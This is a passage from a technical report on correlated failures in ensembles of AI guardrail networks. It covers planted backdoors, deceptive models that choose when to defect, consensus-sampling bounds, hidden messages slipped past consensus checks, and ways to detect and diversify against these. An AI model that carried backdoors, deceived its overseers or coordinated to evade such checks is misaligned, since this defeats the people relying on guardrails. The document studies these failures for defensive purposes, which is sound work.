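A backdoor is behaviour planted in a network that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in versions of one Qwen model, including one that made it comply with harmful requests and one that made it refuse harmless ones. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to the clean and altered models and used a sparse autoencoder to list the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

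Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five features on four backdoors they had not used to find the features. The table shows how much each backdoor's success fell when they suppressed the feature that worked best against it.

| Backdoor | Reduction in success |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% |
| Mislabelling the sentiment of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 96% |
| Dangerous advice for users in one country | 81% |
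| Mislabelling the sentiment of a text, planted by editing weights | 42% |

Picking the best feature for each backdoor makes the result look stronger than it is. The feature that completely stopped the refusals had no effect on the mislabelling planted by fine-tuning. But amplifying some features produced the planted behaviour without a trigger, so at least part of the shared structure is causal. Mahmoud and colleagues report shared features in Gemma and Llama models too.

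As with the attention heads, the backdoors in each comparison were planted in one base model and may have used features it already had. Backdoors that share features can also have different triggers. If an attacker planted a different backdoor in each of the three guardrail networks, a prompt that triggered one would usually not affect the other two, and the shared features would help the developer find all three backdoors. The greater danger is that all three networks train on the same poisoned data, because they would then respond to the same trigger.

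The final table shows which kind of failure each result suggests. "Within one base" means the result might not hold for networks pre-trained separately.

| Result | What the models shared | What researchers found | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common direction (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) | Mostly similar advice-style data | Similar directions | Data-determination, within one base |
| Dispute over the direction (Li and colleagues) | Base model, but not the format of the data | Directions that were often nearly perpendicular | Data-determination, within one base |
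| Attention heads (Haseeb and Tahir) | Base model and style of data | Three of the top five heads in common | Neither, since the base could explain it |
| Learning schedules (Zhang and colleagues) | Base model and data | No schedule that avoided broad misbehaviour | Data-determination, within one base |
| Acceptable data with bad effects (Bakman and colleagues) | Fine-tuning data only | More misalignment in all four models | Data-determination |
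| Coin and cheese (Langosco and colleagues) | Everything but the seed | The same unintended goal | Data-determination |
| Colour and shape (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | Everything but the seed | Different preferences and rare outliers | Seed-dependence |
| Training history (Brown and Young) | Architecture and training method | Preferences predictable from the history | Data-determination, but with no test of seeds |
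| Subliminal learning (Tang and colleagues) | From everything to almost nothing | Strongest transfer through numbers within one model | Both, since the data carry the trait and the student's pre-training run affects its strength |
| Subliminal learning (Nief and colleagues) | Base model | The sample of numbers mattered more than the training seed | Data-determination, within one base |
| Backdoors (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Base model | Five features in common | Neither, since the base could explain it |

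## What do consensus algorithms guarantee, and under which assumption?

Several algorithms use agreement among models to mathematically guarantee a limit on the harm a faulty or malicious model can do, even if nobody knows which model is at fault. They all assume that enough of the models are free of the fault, so none protects against a failure that every model shares.

### A learner that asks when its candidates disagree

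Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner that imitates a person. It starts with a list of candidate models, each of which gives a probability for every action the person might take. Each candidate has a prior weight, which the learner updates by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the person act. At every step, the learner does three things:

1. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a top group. A candidate belongs to this group if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it.
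2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top group gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the person to choose.

Suppose the learner imitates an engineer who reviews payments. Three candidates in the top group put the chance that the engineer would approve a payment at 95%, 90% and 20%. The learner approves the payment with probability 0.20, blocks it with probability 0.05 and asks the engineer with probability 0.75. One candidate that disagrees with the majority is enough to make the learner ask more often.

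Let w be the prior weight of the true model, the one that describes the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove three main results:

- The true model stays in the top group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in a million, this is 99.9%.
- The learner asks less and less often. It may never stop completely, but the probability of a question tends towards zero.
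- While the true model is in the top group, an event that would be extremely unlikely if the person made every decision is also unlikely when the learner makes most of them. This assumes that an action has the same effect whoever takes it.

Earlier theory covered only environments that reset, such as a driving simulator that supplies a new car after every crash. These results also hold in environments where mistakes are permanent.

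The bounds in the theorems are very weak, however. With the values of w and α above and two possible actions, the third result limits an event's probability under the learner only if its probability under the person has more than ten million zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues suspect that better bounds exist, and their learner did far better in a small simulation. It used about half a million candidate models to imitate a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 32,768 steps, it queried the travel agent about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

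The main assumption is that the true model is among the candidates. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think a close approximation might be enough but do not prove it.

Three trained networks give the learner very few candidates. If all three wrongly predict a 0.95 probability that the engineer would approve a fraudulent payment, the learner approves it 95% of the time and never asks the engineer.

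### Does this solve the problem of deceptive models?

Some candidate models might be deceptive, predicting the person perfectly until a wrong prediction would best serve their goals. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, presents the algorithm as a way to limit what such models can achieve. A deceptive prediction conflicts with the true model's prediction, so the learner asks the person instead of acting on it.

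In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano objected that this could take far too many questions. For example, there could be N candidates, one of them true, and N decisions. On one decision, all the deceptive candidates predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one predicts something different. On each of the other decisions, a single deceptive candidate differs from the correct prediction made by the rest. The learner can't tell whether the candidate that differs is the true one or a deceptive one, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, which Christiano expected to be astronomically large.

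Cohen replied that early observations would quickly rule out most wrong candidates, many at a time. The outcome ultimately depends on how much weight the deceptive candidates have compared with the true one.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, sketched an algorithm that shows this for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the deceptive candidates have a total weight of at most ε, and the true one has a weight of at least δ. The learner acts only if the candidates on one side outweigh those on the other by more than ε, or if all the remaining candidates agree. In the first case, removing every deceptive candidate would not change which side leads. The number of questions is roughly

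log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If ε is 1% and δ is 0.1%, that is about 17 questions. Christiano agreed that this settles how many questions are needed if the person's choices contain no randomness, but he gave a substantial probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising for an honest one to need 100 bits more than a deceptive one. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a deceptive model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its parts, for instance if it generates a long program and then runs it.

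They also disagreed about timing. Cohen thought many deceptive candidates would choose the same especially valuable moments, so one question would expose them all. Christiano thought a competent deceiver would avoid moments when others were likely to trigger a question. Both arguments assume the deceivers have some idea of what the others will do.

Evan Hubinger first objected that the algorithm avoids the problem by assuming a perfect Bayesian, which a trained neural network isn't. Rohin Shah pointed out that Bayesian updating represents the training process here, not the model it selects, and that the selected model can still be deceptive. Hubinger withdrew the objection but maintained that most of the danger comes from the ways real training differs from Bayesian updating.

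Christiano compared training a neural network to finding the single most probable candidate, whereas the consensus algorithm has to consult every plausible one. An ensemble of three training runs might therefore contain only deceptive networks even if an honest candidate has substantial weight, and the algorithm could not recover the missing candidate.

Christiano also asked whether it is always safe to stop and ask. If many systems use similar models, they might all stop at the same time, which would be a correlated failure. Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation in general. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they reject several arguments that depend on part of the learner going rogue.

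### How consensus sampling works

The algorithm of Kalai and colleagues needs only a few finished models, and none of them has to be a perfect description of anything. A developer has k models and hopes that at least s of them are safe. For each prompt, consensus sampling follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would give this output. Language models allow this, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
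3. Accept the output with probability (mean of the s smallest probabilities) / (mean of all k probabilities).
4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

If all the models are equally likely to produce an output, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it. If only one model is likely to produce it, the ratio is close to zero.

The chance of drawing a particular output in one round is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio leaves the mean of the s smallest, which can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give to that output. Since there are at most R rounds, it follows that

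chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models).

Here a model's risk is the chance that it produces an unsafe output for the prompt. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", even if nobody can recognise an unsafe output or knows which models are safe.

The bound also limits how much information a malicious minority can hide in an output. It can affect only which of R outputs from the safe models the algorithm releases, or whether the algorithm releases any. This choice conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or 2 bits if R is 3. The limit applies to each output separately, so an attacker could still send a long message over many outputs.

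### Three models, with one or two flawed

Suppose three AI agents each respond to the same request with either a safe or an unsafe command. A good agent gives the unsafe command with probability 0.01, and a flawed agent with probability 0.9. The developer sets s to 2.

With one flawed agent, the two smallest probabilities for the unsafe command are 0.01 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.01. For the safe command they are 0.1 and 0.99, with a mean of 0.545. An accepted command is therefore unsafe with probability

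0.01 / (0.01 + 0.545) = 1.8%.

With two flawed agents, the two means are 0.455 and 0.1, and the result is

0.455 / (0.455 + 0.1) = 82%.

The table also shows what happens if the developer sets s to 1.

| Flawed agents | s | Unsafe share of accepted commands | Unsafe share if we pick an agent at random | Chance of abstaining after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1.8% | 31% | 9% |
| Two | 2 | 82% | 60% | 9% |
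| One | 1 | 9.1% | 31% | 70% |
| Two | 1 | 9.1% | 60% | 70% |

With two flawed agents and s = 2, consensus sampling does worse than a random pick because the flawed agents now outnumber the good one. The algorithm accepts only 25% of the safe commands it draws but 75% of the unsafe ones. The bound still holds, but it is useless because the two safest agents have a mean risk of 0.455, which over three rounds gives an upper limit of 137%.

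Setting s to 1 protects the developer as long as one agent is good, but the algorithm then abstains far more often, and a single malicious agent can force it to abstain by giving every reasonable output a tiny probability. If only one agent is flawed, accepted commands are riskier with s = 1 than with s = 2, because s = 1 makes the algorithm reject so many safe commands.

The developer can't tell from the algorithm's behaviour which row of the table applies. With s = 2, the algorithm abstains equally often whether one or two agents are flawed. The developer therefore has to choose s using other evidence about how often the agents share their flaws.

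Suppose three agents are each flawed on 1% of prompts. If their flaws are independent, at least two agents are flawed on only 0.03% of prompts. If all the flaws instead fall on the same 2% of prompts, and each agent is flawed on a random half of those, at least two agents are flawed on 1% of prompts, as often as a single agent is.

### Backdoors, jailbreaks and hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues expect their algorithm to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. To get past it, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, or two out of three if s is 2. But a jailbreak can work on most of the models without anyone tampering with them, as some prompts did on every pre-training run Chang and colleagues tested.

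The bound multiplies the safe models' risk by R, so the size of that risk matters too. In a 2025 talk, Adam Kalai guessed that a jailbreak might succeed on a current model 5% of the time. With ten rounds (R = 10), the bound would allow 50%. But an honest model would produce a particular 20-bit secret message by chance only about once in a million outputs, so the bound for that risk would be about one in 100,000.

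Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on pictures with hidden messages. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", they used three image sources, one of which hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never released one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

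Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. The two honest sources were the same image model, so they always gave a picture the same probability. The dishonest source was easy to recognise because it gave its own picture a probability of 1 and all others a probability of 0. Half of all rounds should then end in an accepted picture, so the algorithm should abstain 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6% of the time with one, two, three and four rounds. The results are consistent with these rates, given that there were only 30 prompts.

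### When safe models have little in common

Separately trained models may rarely agree this well. We measure the overlap between two models by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each possible output and adding these up. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. Two models can give equally safe advice and still have almost no overlap because they word it differently. Overlap tends to shrink as answers get longer, and Kalai and colleagues cite experiments that found little overlap even between models trained by the same method.

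If two of three models are safe (s = 2) and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. It takes 44 rounds to bring this limit below 1%, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the risk of the safest models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off between abstaining and worst-case risk.

A developer therefore faces conflicting requirements, because models from different teams are less likely to share a flaw but also less likely to produce the same text. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a small model that is too weak to hide anything dangerous. Large models could give it short hints, or judge whether its answers are valid, so that the final text stays close to what the small model would write.

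Getting outputs to overlap is a much smaller problem for a guardrail that only answers "safe" or "harmful", because two networks that give the same verdict have produced the same output.

### An algorithm that never abstains

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical. They also point out that malicious models can make the algorithm reject safe outputs by working together to give those outputs very low probabilities. Their version, reliable consensus sampling, records the rejected outputs. After R rejections, it shortlists up to s of those that came closest to acceptance. It then releases the shortlisted output with the highest total for its k − s largest model probabilities.

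If Z is the chance that a round ends in an accepted output, and ρ is the chance that this fallback releases an unsafe one, then

chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × (mean risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ.

Cui and colleagues assume that only a minority of the models are unsafe, and argue that the second term becomes negligible as R grows. But that requires Z to be reasonably large. If the safe models hardly overlap, Z is tiny and the algorithm nearly always reaches the fallback. The guarantee is therefore weak in the cases where the original algorithm would have abstained.

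The fallback can also favour a malicious model. In a case like the picture test, the dishonest source gives its own picture a probability of 1, so the fallback selects that picture whenever it is on the shortlist. The fallback would release the hidden message about 22% of the time with two rounds and 1.4% with five, whereas the original algorithm would almost never release it.

Cui and colleagues tested both algorithms with simulated malicious models. They report a "safe rate", the share of cases in which the answer came from a safe model, so an abstention counts as a failure. The share of answers from unsafe models can be calculated from their other figures.

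| Malicious models | Algorithm | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | Original | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| A minority | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Working together | Original | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Working together | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The new version is much more useful, but it released about twice as many answers from unsafe models. It is the better choice if a missing answer does as much harm as a bad one. A guardrail can usually block the action when it gets no verdict, so the original suits it better. An answer from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, though, and neither algorithm is meant to reject an answer that the safe models would readily give too.

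### Repeating the training to catch a backdoor

Agreement can also help a developer check how a network was trained. Developers often pay cloud companies to train their networks, and a dishonest company could plant a backdoor during training. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) have one company do the whole training run and others repeat a few short stretches of it, which the developer picks at random. The other companies start each stretch from the same intermediate weights and train on the same data.

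The networks from honest servers differ only because of randomness, such as the order of the training examples, so they behave almost identically. A server that also trains a backdoor into its network returns one that behaves differently. To detect this, Jia and colleagues compare how the networks' classifications change when parts of an image are hidden. They look for the tightest cluster among these differences and test whether the main server's network belongs to it.

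Jia and colleagues used 16 servers at a time, of which eight were honest and eight each planted a different backdoor. Over 15 such tests, the method classified 239 of the 240 servers correctly, and its one mistake was classifying an honest server as dishonest. The method did not need an honest majority, because networks with different backdoors don't resemble one another. Six honest servers were enough for an accuracy above 95% when they made up only 27% of the total. If the dishonest servers all planted the same backdoor, their networks could form a separate cluster, and Jia and colleagues assume that this doesn't happen.

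The protection also depends on how much training the developer repeats. In one example, the developer repeats nine of the run's 45 stretches on seven additional servers, which takes 1.4 times as much compute as the original training. This covers 20% of the run, so a backdoor inserted in a single training step has a 20% chance of falling within a repeated stretch. A backdoor inserted that briefly may fade as training continues, so a real attacker would probably have to risk exposure more often.

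Unlike an ensemble, this method works best when the networks are as similar as possible. They start from the same weights and train only briefly, so the networks from honest servers differ little. This makes tampering easier to detect, but the method can't detect a failure that comes from the shared training recipe. If the developer's own data contain a backdoor, for example, every honest server will reproduce it.

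A developer who can't repeat parts of a run could instead order two finished models from separate providers. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, search for a pattern that, when added to an input, makes the two models' internal representations differ as much as possible, as a trigger that works on only one model would. They then fine-tune the models to check whether the pattern is a planted trigger or an ordinary adversarial example.

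Wang and colleagues note that both models may have a backdoor. If it is the same backdoor, the models will respond to its trigger in much the same way, and comparing them may not reveal it.

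## How can shared failures be measured and reduced?

Before using a consensus algorithm, a developer has to estimate how many of the models will be free of any given flaw. One way to do this is to train more models than the algorithm needs and compare their failures. These comparisons also show which changes to a training recipe make failures less alike.

### Separating data, run and post-training

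In a nested experiment, a developer picks several datasets, pre-trains several times on each, and post-trains every resulting base model with several seeds. Two datasets, two pre-training runs per dataset, and two seeds per base model would produce eight networks, and the developer can then measure the share of dangerous actions that each one misses.

| Dataset | Pre-training run | Misses, post-training seed 1 | Misses, post-training seed 2 |
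|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3% | 5% |
| A | 2 | 7% | 9% |
| B | 3 | 9% | 11% |
| B | 4 | 13% | 15% |

We can split the variance by starting with the smallest difference. The variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. Copies of one run differ by 2 points, so the variance from post-training is 2. The averages of two runs on one dataset differ by 4 points, which gives a variance of 8. Post-training contributes 2/2 = 1 of this, because each average covers two copies, which leaves 7 for the runs. The datasets' averages are 6% and 12%, which gives a variance of 18. Runs and post-training contribute 7/2 + 2/4 = 4 of this, which leaves 14 for the data.

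Chang and colleagues split the average jailbreak vulnerability of their 150 models into the same three parts.

| Source of variance | Share in the example | Share in Chang and colleagues' models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 61% | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pre-training run | 30% | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training order | 9% | 19% | 11% to 37% |

The intervals are wide even with 25 datasets, so eight networks would give only a very rough idea.

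A split like this helps a developer decide which stage of training to repeat. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a single model's vulnerability was typically 3.44 percentage points away from the long-run average for its dataset, and comparing two datasets using one model from each would have put them in the wrong order 23% of the time. Averaging over three pre-training runs per dataset reduced the typical error from 3.44 points to 1.99. Based on the shares in the table, post-training each of those three runs twice would reduce it only to about 1.8 points, while using six pre-training runs, each post-trained once, would reduce it to about 1.4.

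The shares of variance also depend on the behaviour being measured. *ReScraper* (2026) reports results for models with 400 million weights, pre-trained with five seeds on each of two web corpora. Scores on a general benchmark averaged 0.154 for the first corpus and 0.142 for the second, and every run on the first beat every run on the second. By the calculation above, the data account for about 84% of the variance here, although two corpora are far too few to generalise from.

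All these figures describe how often networks fail. To see whether they fail on the same actions, a developer also has to record every network's verdict on every action and compare the verdicts for each pair of networks. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, whether networks failed on the same actions depended much more on the pre-training run than on the dataset.

### A difference that ordinary scores don't reveal

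The result of one training run can be a very poor predictor of the next. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text described relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but did not include the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, while the test examples mixed the two groups.

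The models' final pre-training losses were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Choosing models by their loss would hardly have helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among those 15. Repeating the fine-tuning with new seeds usually changed little. Yang and Park found that success depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on either alone.

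### What do clean runs prove?

Suppose that a developer tests k independent training runs for a fault and finds it in none of them. If the fault appears in a share p of all runs, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If all k runs show the fault, the same reasoning gives a lower bound of 0.05^(1/k).

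| Runs tested | Upper bound if none shows the fault | Lower bound if all show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |

Three runs can therefore all be free of a fault that most runs have. If all three have the fault, that is still weak evidence that the data determine it, because a fault that appears in 37% of runs would appear in all three 5% of the time. The unusual ability appeared in 15 of Yang and Park's 278 models. At that rate, three new runs would all lack it 85% of the time, and ten would all lack it 57% of the time.

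Few developers can afford many more runs than that. At the 15,000 GPU-hours per run that Chang and colleagues cite for a model with 7 billion weights, 59 runs would take about a century on one GPU. If a run of a leading model cost $100 million, 59 runs would cost $5.9 billion. Researchers therefore tend to measure variation between runs only in small models, as *ReScraper* did, and hope that larger models behave similarly.

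Repeating only the end of a training run takes less compute than repeating all of it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers repeated the last 10% of training for a model with 1.6 billion weights on three separate sets of text. The average score on ten tests stayed between 55.5% and 55.7%, although scores on one test differed by 1.7 points. This probably understates the variation between full runs, because the three versions shared the chaotic early phase that makes runs diverge. A stable average can also hide changes in safety behaviour. Chang and colleagues cite research in which versions of one model refused differently after identical post-training, although only the last 1% of their pre-training text differed.

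The bound in the table covers only faults that the test can recognise. If the test detects the fault in only half of the runs that have it, the bound doubles, so the fault rate could be as high as 52% after ten clean runs. The bound is much weaker for faults that appear only under rare conditions. Suppose a guardrail network approves a dangerous action on one input in a million, and the developer tries 10,000 random inputs on each network. The test will find the fault in about 1% of the networks that have it. Even if every run had the fault, there would be a 55% chance that 59 runs all looked clean.

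Testing each network on 3 million inputs would raise the detection rate to 95%, and would usually take far less compute than more pre-training runs. If the training data determines a fault, thoroughly testing one network is enough, since nearly every other run has the same fault. More runs help find faults that depend on the random seed. Neither more testing nor more runs will reveal a backdoor whose trigger is a phrase that random inputs practically never contain.

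### Which changes make failures less alike?

The most systematic comparison, *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021), covered 82 image networks. It paired a standard network, ResNet-50, with others that differed from it in increasingly fundamental ways. Most comparisons used only networks with accuracies between 74% and 78%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the result.

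They measured the share of pictures that exactly one network of a pair classified correctly. If the two networks fail on shares e₁ and e₂ of the inputs, and exactly one of them fails on a share d, then both fail on a share

(e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2.

When two guardrail networks each miss 10% of dangerous actions, 6% of dangerous actions get past both if the networks disagree on 8% of them, but only 2% do if they disagree on 16%.

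The value of d rose as Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues changed the initial weights, then training settings such as the learning rate, then the architecture, then the objective and finally the dataset. The networks' internal features also became less redundant. The table shows how many features from a pair of networks a simple classifier needed to reach 76% accuracy, where a lower number means the two networks duplicated each other less.

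| What differed from ResNet-50 | Features needed |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 2,304 |
| Training settings | 2,057 |
| Architecture | 1,392 |
| Dataset, and often the objective | 512 |

Training with new random seeds is the least effective of these changes, but it doesn't reduce accuracy and requires only more computing power. By contrast, combining ResNet-50 with ALIGN, a network that learned to match web images with their captions, raised accuracy to 83.4%, from about 76% for each network alone.

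### Does it help to divide up the data?

A developer with one large dataset could give each of the three guardrail networks a separate third. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite research on this kind of division, in which ensembles of networks trained on random portions of the data were no more accurate than one network trained on all of it. Each network has less data to learn from, so it is less accurate on its own.

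Random portions of a dataset also have nearly the same faults. If reviewers wrongly approved a certain kind of fraud 3,000 times in the full dataset, each third will contain about 1,000 of those mistakes, and all three networks can learn to approve it. Dividing the data by reviewer would be better, since each reviewer's habits would then affect only one network. Random division helps against a very rare fault, such as a single poisoned document, because it can end up in only one third.

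Changing the dataset altogether should help more, as it did for image networks. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, changing the dataset added little to the effect of a new run, probably because all 25 datasets were similar web text. In the image experiment, ALIGN differed in both the kind of examples it learned from and its training objective, so we can't separate their effects.

Training a network on a different dataset may also make it weaker. If a developer trained one guardrail network on the weaker of the two corpora in *ReScraper*, its benchmark score would be about 8% lower. This can still be worthwhile. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that adding a weaker network sometimes improved a stronger one. A ResNet-50 had 76.2% accuracy alone, but 77.7% when combined with a version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, that had only 63.3%. CLIP was better at recognising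 man-made objects, and ResNet-50 was better at recognising nature. But if any network in a guardrail can block an action, a weaker one may also raise many more false alarms.

### Why can different texts teach the same mistakes?

Two web corpora can have no documents in common and still contain the same human errors, because people learn from the same textbooks and copy one another's mistakes. Suppose 60% of documents about a certain kind of invoice give the same wrong advice. In a random sample of 10,000 such documents, the share will almost always be between 59% and 61%, so if two models are trained on separate samples, the wrong advice will be more common in both training sets. Larger samples make this even more certain.

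If two companies train their models on answers from the same third model, that model becomes another source of shared errors, because both are trained to reproduce its mistakes. Yang and Park trained two of their weaker models to reproduce a stronger model's predictions on ordinary training text. This brought their predictions closer to the stronger model's, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence falling from 0.06 to 0.03 in one case and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other.

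Developers still have good reasons to train models on other models' outputs. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong models improved most on tasks where their mistakes had differed most from the weaker models' mistakes. Developers therefore have the most reason to use this training when two models complement each other, but it will tend to erase some of the differences that made the models useful together.

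To keep three guardrail networks independent, a developer would have to know where their training text came from, including any text that other models wrote. This is difficult with a network from another company, which may not publish its sources.

### Different architectures and developers

Image networks with different architectures made less similar errors than networks with different random seeds, but they did not specialise in particular kinds of picture the way CLIP and ResNet-50 did. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture or a developer had only a fairly small effect on how similar language models' errors were.

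For some tasks, using models from different developers barely reduces shared errors. When Zou and Liu asked models for the effects of various features, the errors of two Gemini models had a correlation of 0.986, and those of a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.957. These pairs are equivalent to only 1.01 and 1.02 independent models, respectively. After Zou and Liu statistically removed the effect of the models' shared misreading of the question, the correlations fell on real datasets but persisted on a randomised one. Asking a clearer question might therefore help more than adding another company's model, though not in every case.

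Mixing models helped more with the programs that Nogueira and colleagues studied, and it reduced the overlap between failures about twice as much on edge cases as on ordinary inputs. But failures on edge cases were more correlated to begin with, so even mixed groups had less protection there.

Company names are a crude guide to which models to combine. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* proposes a measure that needs only samples of the models' writing. A file-compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with many patterns in common take up less space together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

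[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)).

For example, two texts that each compress to 1,000 bytes are at a distance of 0.4 if they compress to 1,400 bytes together, and 0.95 if they compress to 1,950. The study compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and corrected the distances for differences in how often each character occurs. It also measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other benchmarks. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones.

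Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such trend. The compression measure predicted fewer shared errors on all ten benchmarks after controlling for the models' abilities, but the relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. A developer can use the measure to shortlist models, but would then have to test whether those models miss different dangerous actions.

### Training networks to fail differently

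Instead of hoping that networks turn out different, a developer can reward difference during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, did this for adversarial examples by training several image networks together:

1. Take a picture of a dog and alter it slightly until a layer of network A responds to it as it would to a cat.
2. Train networks B and C to classify the altered picture as a dog.
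3. Do the same with altered pictures made for B and for C.

Each network still has some weaknesses but learns to avoid those of the others. In an ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for an earlier method that encouraged different outputs. The table shows how often each ensemble was right, along with the loss in accuracy and the added training time.

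| Training method | Ordinary pictures | Attacks made on other networks | Weaker attacks made on the ensemble itself | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 37.4% | 10.5 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 11.5 |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 71.4% | not given |

DVERGE lowers ordinary accuracy by only 2.6 points, but its protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing about it. When the attacker designed attacks using other ensembles trained with DVERGE, accuracy fell from about 51% to 24%. Training networks to differ can also fail for particular pairs. In one ensemble of five, trained with larger alterations, 79% of the adversarial examples for one network still fooled one of the others.

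*TRS* (2021) instead trains networks to have gradients that are close to perpendicular. A network's gradient for a picture shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's loss. If two networks' gradients are perpendicular, a small change to the picture that harms one network should barely affect the other. But the gradients may point the same way a short distance from the picture, so *TRS* also penalises networks whose loss changes steeply nearby.

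On the same kind of small pictures, with the attacker able to see the whole ensemble, penalising similar gradients alone left an accuracy of 0% against one standard attack. Adding the second penalty raised accuracy to 50.5%, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE, though it fell to 15.1% when the permitted alteration was doubled. *TRS* reports a negligible loss of ordinary accuracy. The second penalty also makes each network harder to fool by itself, so greater diversity probably does not explain the whole improvement.

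Recent work by Yang and Park suggests that penalising similar outputs may not be enough to reduce shared failures. When they trained a weak model to match a strong model's predictions, the two chose the same next token slightly more often, but the weak model's accuracy on the mixed-city test stayed at about 7%. When they trained it to match the strong model's internal activations, accuracy rose to about 28%. They did not test training models to differ, but if that has the same limitation, two networks could learn to give different outputs on the training data while keeping the same underlying weakness.

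These training objectives also need examples of the failure. A developer could adapt DVERGE to jailbreaks by training each guardrail network to resist the jailbreaks that work on the other two. But nobody can produce such examples for a hidden objective that hasn't been discovered.

### Is another kind of check better than another network?

Some safety researchers would spend money on checks that don't depend on a trained network's judgement. For example, a formal proof can establish that a program never deletes files outside one folder, and weighing a delivery before paying for it can reveal that invoiced goods never arrived. Whatever misleads the networks reviewing the program or invoice doesn't affect these checks.

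But such checks work for few questions. The proof is no use for judging a payment, and the scales can't detect that the supplier's bank details belong to a criminal. A proof also depends on a correct description of what is safe. If the developer forgot that the folder contains the only backups, the program could be proved safe and still destroy them.

Whether it is better to add a third network or a proof depends on what the existing networks miss. Suppose two guardrail networks miss the same 0.5% of dangerous actions. A third network that catches half of these would reduce the figure to 0.25%, while a perfectly reliable proof that applies to only a fifth of them would reduce it to 0.4%, so the third network would be better. But if the training data determines which actions the networks miss, a third network trained with the same recipe would catch almost none of them, and even a narrow proof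 would be more useful.

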